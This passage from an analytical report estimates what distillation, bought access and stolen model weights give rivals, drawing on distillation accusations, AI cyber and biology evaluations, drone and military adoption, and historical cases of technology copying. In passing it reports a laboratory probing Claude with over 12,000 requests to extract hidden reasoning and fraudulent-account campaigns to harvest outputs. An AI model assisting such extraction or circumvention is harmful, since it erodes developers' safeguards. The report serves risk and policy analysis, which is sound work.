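An account also lets a customer collect a model's answers for distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The model that gives the answers is the *teacher*, and the one that learns from them is the *student*. The work has four stages:

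1. **Collecting.** The copier sends the teacher many requests in the areas where it is strongest. Most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes concentrated on programming, tool use and long tasks.
2. **Cleaning.** The copier removes wrong, repetitive and unsuitable answers, and also has to look for sabotage. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports official advice that developers secretly alter their answers to suspected copiers or switch them to a weaker model.
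3. **Training on the answers.** The student learns to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The student attempts tasks itself, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. The teacher can write the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

In the third stage, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

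*loss = −average of ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)*

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, the loss for that token is 2.3. At 90%, it is 0.1. Training reduces this loss, so the student learns to write what the teacher would write, but only for requests similar to those in the collection. Distillation needs a strong base model, already trained on languages, facts and programming, because even millions of answers cover a small part of what a frontier model learned in its main training run.

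The cost of each stage can be roughly estimated. Suppose a company has 151 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, the largest number of answers that Anthropic has attributed to one campaign. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. For a student with 49 billion active parameters, the same as Mistral Large 4, one pass through the answers takes about 4.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. H200 chips running at 40% of their full speed would need 31,000 chip-hours, which cost $62,000 at $2 an hour.

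The answers would probably cost more than the training. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), citing Fortune, puts the price of Claude Fable's output at $50 per million tokens. At that price, 151 million answers averaging about 1,000 tokens each would cost about $7.6 million. A copier who uses cheaper models, shares subscriptions or steals keys would pay less, but answers with long reasoning would cost more.

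Reinforcement learning also needs more compute than training on the answers. If the student makes 100 attempts at each of 50,000 tasks and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 250 billion tokens. Generating them would cost about $130,000 at DeepSeek's $0.52 per million tokens, and training on the results would add about $100,000. The numbers of attempts, tasks and tokens are guesses, and several rounds on harder tasks could cost millions of dollars.

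Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so American limits on chip exports also limit copying. This is convincing for building the base model and perhaps for reinforcement learning. It is much less convincing for collecting answers and training on them, since Anthropic's own chips generate the answers and training on them could take five days on 256 rented chips.

A group without a base model could start from an open-weight one. But it may have little reason to distil anything, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so anyone can already download models with any abilities the companies copied from Claude.

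### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. In a letter to two American senators dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Exame summarises figures from September that are larger still.

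| Company accused | When Anthropic disclosed it | Exchanges | Accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | part of the 24,000 | not given |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | hundreds | not given |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | part of the 24,000 | not given |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
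| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | over 12 million | not given | 14 days in July 2026 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so some exchanges may be counted in both. The average account made about 1,150 exchanges in the June figures and 43,000 in the September figures. If both counts are right, a copier can get far more out of each account than the earlier campaigns did, and the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much someone has copied.

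Anthropic based its accusations on network addresses, account details and patterns in the requests. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders can't check this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it asked Congress in its June letter to penalise companies that distil American models and to stop them getting advanced chips.

The NSA, CISA and FBI have since made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names the same four companies as well as StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

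Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, so GPT-5's answers could only have gone into later versions. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted in February would cost only $7,500, at 1,000 tokens per answer and $50 per million tokens. Any large missing cost would have to come mostly from other developers' models or from exchanges Anthropic didn't count.

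Critics question the motives behind the accusations. An article published by Fudan University, in Shanghai, treats them as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. A commentator in ASIS International wrote that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Rivalry may explain why the American government publicised the campaigns, but it doesn't explain the traffic Anthropic says it recorded.

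### How much ability carries over

Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). He added that they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost (ASIS International). Both could be true if a copier collects answers mainly for the kinds of task benchmarks measure.

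Anthropic is more worried about abilities spreading beyond the copied tasks. In its own experiments, it found that distillation could greatly improve a student's programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The student could also become more capable in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about either, because better reasoning helps with nearly every subject. The teacher's safeguards didn't carry over to the student. Anthropic published no scores with these claims, so they don't show how close a student comes to its teacher.

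Developers hide much of their models' reasoning, which limits what a student model can learn from the answers. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests to find ones that would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

The behavior of the accused companies and other Chinese users also suggests that the copies are still worse than the originals. According to Exame, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot's customers then received Claude's answers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* says that even researchers on Chinese military projects used Claude, possibly because it was better or more convenient than Chinese models. However, Moonshot and DeepSeek may have forwarded the requests only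 to collect training data.

Stanford researchers found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Newsday. The finding can't show how much distillation contributed, because the Chinese companies also do their own research.

Someone copying a model through its outputs can only learn from models they can use. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that, according to Anthropic's June letter, Alibaba wanted to give Qwen the advanced abilities of Mythos Preview. But in September Anthropic wrote that it had seen no attempts to distil that model, which is not open to the public. Any resemblance to Mythos Preview would have to come indirectly, through weaker Claude models. Someone who steals weights, however, could take a model that the developer has never released.

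Copiers also have to collect outputs again from each new model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. But the student model keeps what it has already learned, even if the developer closes all of the copier's accounts.

### What companies gain from buying access

Lawful buyers have the easiest route because they get the same running model with the seller's support and don't have to hide. They still have to connect the model to their own data, decide which tasks to give it, check its work and change how their staff work. That work limits how much they gain, even if the model does its own part very quickly.

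A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time a software company needs for a release, and a model makes this part three times as fast. The rest of the work takes as long as before:

*new time = 0.6 + 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.73*

The company can then produce about 1.4 times as many releases (1 / 0.73). Even if writing code took no time, the company could produce only about 1.7 times as many, because people would still have to plan, review and test the software. These numbers are only an example, and a company whose model also helped with planning and testing would gain more.

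### Is it easier for a thief?

In some ways a thief's position is easier than a company's. A company has to protect its customers' data, follow the law and correct mistakes that could cost it money. A thief can ignore most of this and tolerate a high failure rate. GTG-1002 could fail at most of its targets and still get valuable information from the rest, whereas a bank could not use a system that mishandled five out of six payments.

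People still limit how much a criminal or spy can do. If GTG-1002's operators did 10% to 20% of the work themselves and could not speed up that part, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many operations with Claude. That gain is much larger than in the software example, but it requires operators who know which targets matter and can recognise a false result.

The thief's position is harder in other ways. A company can hire specialists openly and plan around a contract, while someone with a fraudulent account may lose it at any time.

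Secrecy is another reason to prefer weights to access. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's operations in detail, down to the minutes its operators spent on approvals, because the group sent all its requests to Anthropic's servers. The developer would have no such record if a government ran stolen weights on its own chips.

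## How much more is needed when the model must act in the physical world?

A government with stolen model weights on its own chips could use them immediately for work done entirely on computers, such as breaking into a network. To get results in a laboratory or on a battlefield, it would also need equipment, materials, factories and trained people.

### An attack that stays on computers

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next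 best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, not the industrial ones. An attack of this kind could do physical damage without the attacker building any machinery, because it would use the victim's.

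AISI provided several things that a real operator would have to supply. It told the model what to attack and put it inside the network, whereas a criminal must first find a way in. It also allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which many criminal groups could afford. The simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

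The lack of defenders also lets an operator fail and try again with little consequence. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an operator who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

The operator's skill now matters much less against undefended targets. RAND gave people AI chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours to solve a set of hacking challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code with two newer models solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required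 almost no knowledge of hacking, and otherwise only dealt with programs that had stopped responding.

The newer models were also more capable, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from letting the model act for itself. But an agent can type its own commands, so it no longer matters much whether the user could. In an ordinary laboratory, the model still needs the user to do the physical work.

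### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models could help beginners do the physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

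The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which participants had used a model.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the models mainly by how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

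The group with models did have a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

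After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

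The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the core tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of people to finish without models and 40.4% with them, but so few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study also left out much of what a real project would need. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. In other ways, the conditions were harder than in real life, because participants could not ask anyone for help or study in the evenings.

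### Was the problem skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the weak effect is tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handwork is easier to learn by watching than by reading instructions. But more than half of the people without models managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

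The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by RAND and SecureBio of the participants' conversations with the models. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only obstacle. Newer models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better advice should help novices most, because they may not notice a mistake that an expert would catch.

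The trial's result is therefore probably too low for current models, but nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Two other kinds of evidence suggest that problems remain. The first comes from *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but met only about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

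Reilly and colleagues based the criteria on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally good plan. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge, so a better harness or more post-training could probably raise the scores.

The second kind of evidence concerns robots, which could in principle do the physical work instead of the novice. *LabVLA* (2026) presents a model that can control robots through several fixed procedures in simulated laboratories. The paper describes a substantial gap between these results and a system that a scientist would trust with a real experiment, because in real laboratories equipment drifts out of adjustment, chemicals vary and samples get contaminated.

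Some laboratories already run experiments with little human help. A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials, combines robots, databases and software that interprets measurements and selects the next experiment. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, adding a language model to such a laboratory makes it more flexible but doesn't remove the engineering work. Someone who stole a model would still have to buy or build the robots and connect them.

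Even a large improvement in laboratory skill might have a smaller effect on the final outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial result, in which AI made novices five times as successful, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it fits the view that laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker would need.

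### What a drone force needs besides a model

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) examines why armed forces are slow to adopt AI, using autonomous drones as a case study. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed American officials, engineers and people with experience in Ukraine.

A frontier model is too large for a small drone, which can't carry a server with eight data-centre chips. Controlling the drone by radio from a distant server would expose it to jamming, the problem autonomy is supposed to solve. Drones therefore use much smaller models. According to Steckler, the best object-recognition models that run on small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

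Small models can still be very useful. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. These systems still need a pilot. A stolen frontier model could help engineers write such software, but an army can already buy competing products cheaply.

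Drones also need batteries, motors, rare earth minerals and many simple chips, and the United States depends on China for much of this. American rules limit the use of Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in the United States. That may be an exaggeration, but Ukraine has tried for years to stop using Chinese parts and hasn't fully succeeded.

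Someone then has to make the drones in large numbers. Ukraine produces hundreds of thousands a month and uses about 9,000 a day. In 2023 the American government started a programme called Replicator to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, mostly a type that costs about $100,000. Steckler blames slow purchasing procedures as well as weak industry. A small company can sometimes move faster. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, had its LUCAS drone in combat less than a year after winning a $30 million contract, partly because engineers had copied the design from an Iranian drone.

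Testing takes longest when failure is expensive. The Fire Scout, an unmanned American helicopter, first flew about a year after the Navy awarded the contract in 2012, but the Pentagon didn't clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Its drones are cheap enough that soldiers can stop using a type that fails. But too little testing can leave a drone unready for combat. The Switchblade performed badly in Ukraine because its initial tests hadn't prepared it for the amount of jamming there.

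Training drone pilots adds months. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Better autonomy should reduce the skill each pilot needs, but a larger drone force would also need more mechanics, planners and commanders who understand it.

Finally, an armed force needs *doctrine*, its agreed way of fighting. The US Army spent about a decade trying to pair Shadow drones with Apache helicopters. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in as much wind and rain as the Apache, and the pilots had no time to manage it. Some units eventually went to war without their Shadows. Replicator delivered drones without new doctrine, so the units receiving them had no guidance on how to use them.

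### Software-only tools in the military

Steckler thinks military AI tools without a physical part are easier to build and expand because they need no drone factories and are cheaper to test. The best example is Maven, an American system that analyses images and other data to find targets. An official told a journalist that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven used AI to recognise objects in images, and 1,000 a day afterwards. The number rose to 5,000 when Claude was added.

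The number of actual strikes was much lower. The United States hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The two figures may count different things, but they suggest that finding targets no longer limited the number of strikes. The limit may have been aircraft, bombs or the time commanders needed to approve each attack. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* (2023) compares this kind of problem to a car factory that uses AI to triple its output of wheels but can't make any more engines. Steckler adds that the faster strikes have not brought strategic success.

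Software-only tools also have to fit into an existing organisation. In 2024, while Yemen's Houthi forces were attacking shipping and fighting the US Navy, an American warship captain postponed an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training.

Ryan McLean, an Air Force Reserve major who led the Maven programme as it spread through the American military, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the military now has plenty of good software, but that the programs often can't exchange data. The technical standards that would connect them are scattered across networks with different access rules, and the military has published many of these standards as documents for people to read, not as code that programs can use. Engineers in different commands therefore often solve the same problem separately.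 The military's testing process also dates from a time when products took years to develop, while commercial software may change every month.

McLean's account is an insider's opinion and doesn't measure the delay. But it helps explain why a very capable model can take a long time to become useful to a large military. The model can write software to connect two systems, but it can't give engineers permission to use a restricted network or make rival departments agree on a standard.

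Much of this delay is organisational. CSIS describes two Ukrainian volunteers who built a program that finds camouflaged targets and had an army unit using it within weeks. They dealt directly with the soldiers who used it and didn't have to serve a whole military. Maven, by contrast, employed 400 people each year to label images, and the system it trained on desert regions would have needed more work to be used elsewhere. Today's models may need fewer labelled images, but somebody still has to supply current images of the place where the system will be used.

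### Are targeting and surveillance already spreading?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that discussions of AI and national security focus too much on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They are more concerned about surveillance and target selection, for which armed forces already use AI.

Khlaaf and colleagues start their argument with training data. Commercial models learn from enormous collections of text and images that include personal information. An adversary could use such a model to infer things about the people in the data, and developers have no reliable way to prevent this, so anyone with access to the model would have part of a surveillance system. They therefore think that keeping weights secret does little to stop these capabilities from spreading.

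This is convincing for surveillance, because surveillance produces information and needs no factory. They give the example of people who combined a commercial facial recognition service with a language model to work out strangers' names and jobs. A police force that already has cameras and records would only need to connect a model to them.

The argument is weaker for military targeting. Khlaaf and colleagues discuss Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used to select targets in Gaza, but acknowledge that neither is a general-purpose model of the kind that worries them. Many of their other examples are proposals and sales pitches. The American military's Maven system has since provided better evidence that a commercial model can speed up targeting, although the military already had the sensors, the aircraft and years of experience with Maven.

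They also go too far in claiming that keeping weights secret is futile because attackers can extract a model's abilities from its answers. The evidence on distillation suggests that copies made this way are useful but usually worse than the original.

More importantly, they write that an AI system can make serious mistakes and still be used, and that error-prone systems contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. Much of the testing and approval described in Steckler's study exists to prevent such mistakes. A government or armed group that doesn't care whom it hits can skip these steps, so it needs less than a careful military does to use the same model.

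### What a better model can shorten

The time needed for an experiment or a new weapon depends on how many times people have to try:

*total time = attempts × (planning time + physical time per attempt)*

Suppose an experiment needs 10 attempts, each with three days of planning and seven days of waiting for cells to grow, for a total of 100 days. If a model does all the planning instantly, the experiment takes 70 days. If the model's advice also halves the number of attempts, it takes 35. Even with perfect advice, a single attempt would take seven days. For work done on a computer, the wait in each attempt is often only minutes, so a better model can shorten almost the whole process.

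The table applies this distinction to the tasks above.

| Task | What a better model can shorten | What it can't supply or speed up much |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking an undefended network | Nearly all the technical work | Permission to act, and sometimes the first way in |
| Laboratory work | Planning, choosing materials, explaining failures | Equipment, handwork, the growth of cells |
| Drone software | Writing code, testing in simulation | Flight tests under real jamming |
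| Drone production | Design, factory planning, finding substitute parts | Batteries, motors, machines, workers |
| Training | Lessons, simulated practice, some of the flying | Practice with real drones and other units |
| Doctrine and approval | Drafting plans, comparing options | Exercises, commanders' trust and decisions |

The right-hand column could change if better robots took over some of the manual work or commanders let a model make more decisions. But people would first have to build those robots, and commanders would have to accept the risk.

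Steckler expects that a total war with a country such as China would remove a different set of obstacles. Political resistance would disappear first, and purchasing rules would soon follow. Officers would give up old habits once they saw the consequences of keeping them. Testing would get faster, though commanders would still refuse equipment that put their own troops at unacceptable risk. The United States would still lack the parts it can't make, and its workers would still cost far more than workers in lower-wage countries.

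So a country that lacks the necessary factories and supplies would not get them quickly, even with a better model or under the pressure of war. China already has many of them and makes more than 80% of the world's commercial drones. For military uses that depend on mass production, a stolen model would therefore probably be worth more to China than to a country that had the same model but had to import motors and batteries.

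## How does leaked software compare with stolen hardware and hardware designs?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a government stole a frontier model's weights, so there is no record of how long a government took to put stolen weights to use. Other stolen, leaked and purchased technologies have a longer record, and the time needed to use them has varied widely. Hackers used a leaked American hacking tool to launch a worldwide attack within four weeks. Engineers in China had a copy of a Dutch chipmaking machine running in early 2025, but it had not made a working chip by October 2026.

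### Why a copy may not be enough

Cohen and Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" in 1989 and 1990 papers about companies. Companies often do expensive research even though they could buy other people's results, partly because they need related knowledge to recognise a useful discovery and apply it. This knowledge builds up over time, so a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later be unable to use even very valuable discoveries.

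*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) applies the idea of absorptive capacity to weapons. Here, a country's absorptive capacity includes its laboratories, test sites, factories, skilled workers and knowledge from earlier projects. Copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier has these things or can easily get them.

The copier also needs the original maker's know-how, much of which is tacit. An engineer with 30 years in manufacturing may see at once that one design will be easier to make than another, but be unable to explain why. A blueprint records the design the engineers chose but usually not the ones they tried and rejected, and some of the choices look irrational to anyone who wasn't there. Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Gilli and Gilli, who quote that line,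 conclude that someone who wants to reproduce a modern weapon needs access to the people who worked on it.

Model weights are an exception. A copy of the weights file works as well as the original, even though nobody can fully explain what the numbers in a frontier model mean and nobody wrote its skills down as rules.

### A leaked exploit

An *exploit* is software that uses a flaw in a program to make someone else's computer do what the attacker wants. EternalBlue was an exploit for Windows that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, secretly developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Four weeks later, a program called WannaCry used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, where it encrypted the owners' files and demanded a ransom. The attack disrupted many British hospitals, and the American and British governments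 blamed North Korea for it.

The attackers had to add very little. An exploit runs on the victim's computer, so they needed no factory or special chips. They also already had the rest of the attack. An earlier version of WannaCry had infected only a few computers that spring because it had no good way to spread, and EternalBlue provided one.

WannaCry failed as a way of making money, though. The program stopped spreading if a certain web address existed, and a security researcher registered that address on the first day. The attackers also had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, and they collected only about $140,000. The leaked exploit let them launch an enormous attack within weeks, but it did not give them the skill to run it well.

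A government that wants to spy on a particular ministry needs people to choose the target, run the servers, write tools besides the exploit and interpret the information they collect. The attackers behind NotPetya, which began in Ukraine in June 2017, also used EternalBlue, but they first broke into the maker of a widely used Ukrainian accounting program and then sent out their malware as an update to that program. The American and British governments identified them as Russian military. The leak gave them one component, but they had to gain access to Ukrainian companies themselves. GTG-1002, the hackers who built a framework around Claude, likewise brought their own targets, tools and experience.

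Patches can stop a leaked exploit from working, but a developer can't change a stolen model on a thief's computer. Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue used in March 2017, a month before the leak, so the exploit worked only on computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. A stolen model will still be able to do next year whatever it can do today, although other people may have better models by then.

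### Copying weapons was once fairly easy

In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's warships came from British shipyards. Japan bought foreign warships, tested them thoroughly and improved on them, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Germany also built a good equivalent of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made older ones obsolete in 1906. Gilli and Gilli use this case to show how quickly an industrial country could catch up at the time.

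Japan tried again in the 1980s and 1990s, when it was a world leader in high technology and was working openly with the United States. Its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and cost at least twice as much to produce.

The explanation that Gilli and Gilli give is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component may interfere with others, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of components:

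*pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2*

A system with 300 components has about 45,000 pairs of components, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. In most pairs, the two components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Fighter jet software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

Modern weapons also require extreme precision. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. When the Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, it couldn't use the information because Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough. It could use it only after buying suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export rules. Someone who steals model weights but has no chips is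 in a similar position, except that chips are much easier to rent.

The best-known successful copy was made just before aircraft became so complex. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan, and the Soviet government kept them. Its engineers took one apart, measured the pieces and redrew the whole aircraft to use Soviet engines and guns. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947, about two years after Stalin ordered it, and Soviet factories eventually built more than 800. The Soviets had an established aircraft industry and complete, working examples to study. Even so, the bomber was useful for only a few years, because jet fighters soon made it easy to shoot down.

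### Objections to the Gillis' argument

For their modern case, Gilli and Gilli chose China's attempts between 1991 and 2018 to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. China struggled despite having a booming economy, access to world markets and a very large cyber espionage programme.

Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, questioned the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019). The *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth came from new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the *Dreadnought*'s design earlier but built their ships more slowly. Farley thought guided bombs and missiles would be a fairer modern equivalent, because they too combine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. If he is right, the two cases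 differ in the kind of invention as well as the date, so comparing them can't show that complexity alone made copying harder.

He also pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else, as Gilli and Gilli acknowledge in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology among the strategy's limits.

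These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gilli and Gilli ask whether a copier can equal the best weapon in the world, while MITRE asks whether copying gave China a strong military. A copied weapon can be worse than the American original and still be very useful in a war. Similarly, someone who runs a stolen model less well than its developer does may still get most of what they wanted from it.

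China had also prepared for decades. In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that the country was far behind the West in technology. Deng responded with the 863 programme. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (Lewis, 2014) describes it as the first of many programmes that invested in China's scientific and technological base. These programmes paid for what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

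Gilli and Gilli argue that a country cannot rely on its civilian industry to copy weapons. A car factory could make tanks in the First World War, they write, but modern weapons need machine tools and skills that no commercial company has. They are responding to the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who warned that closer links with commercial technology could make military technology more "lootable". Their argument may hold for stealth fighters, but it hardly applies to AI models, which commercial companies make and run on chips bought from other companies. A rival developer uses the same kinds of equipment and employs people with the same training.

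### Machines without the skill to use them

Even a complete machine may be little use to a buyer who can't operate it. In the 1990s Libya began buying centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the secret network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It received a few assembled centrifuges, parts for many more and a design for a nuclear weapon. By the time Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, it had tested only small groups of centrifuges and had not enriched any significant amount of uranium.

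Libya had few engineers who could assemble thousands of delicate centrifuges and keep them spinning together. It was also still waiting for important parts, some of which Western governments intercepted at sea that October. A buyer of an AI model would avoid much of this trouble. Instead of assembling and balancing each machine separately, as Libya would have had to, anyone with one working copy of a model can make a thousand identical ones for almost nothing, if they have the chips.

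### China's copy of the most complex chipmaking machine

A spy who copied the design files for Nvidia's newest chip would still need a factory to make it. The most advanced factories depend on *extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines*, which use light of a very short wavelength to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Each machine costs about $250 million and has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). ASML has never sold one in China because Western export controls forbid it.

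Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines and finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's best machines are about the size of a school bus. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip.

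The project collected what ASML had never sold to China:

- **People.** Many of the engineers were recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff, who worked under false names. China was offering semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Reuters' sources thought the copy would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.
- **Parts.** The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the real buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies.
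- **Practice.** About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while a camera at each desk filmed them. Anyone who reassembled a component successfully got a bonus.

The cameras were presumably meant to record skills that otherwise only the graduates would have. The effort fits the theory of tacit knowledge well, since China had the parts and still paid very generously for the people.

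The optics were the hardest part to copy. EUV light can't pass through ordinary lenses, so the machines use extremely precise mirrors, which the German company Zeiss takes months to make. The Chinese team has struggled to get comparable ones.

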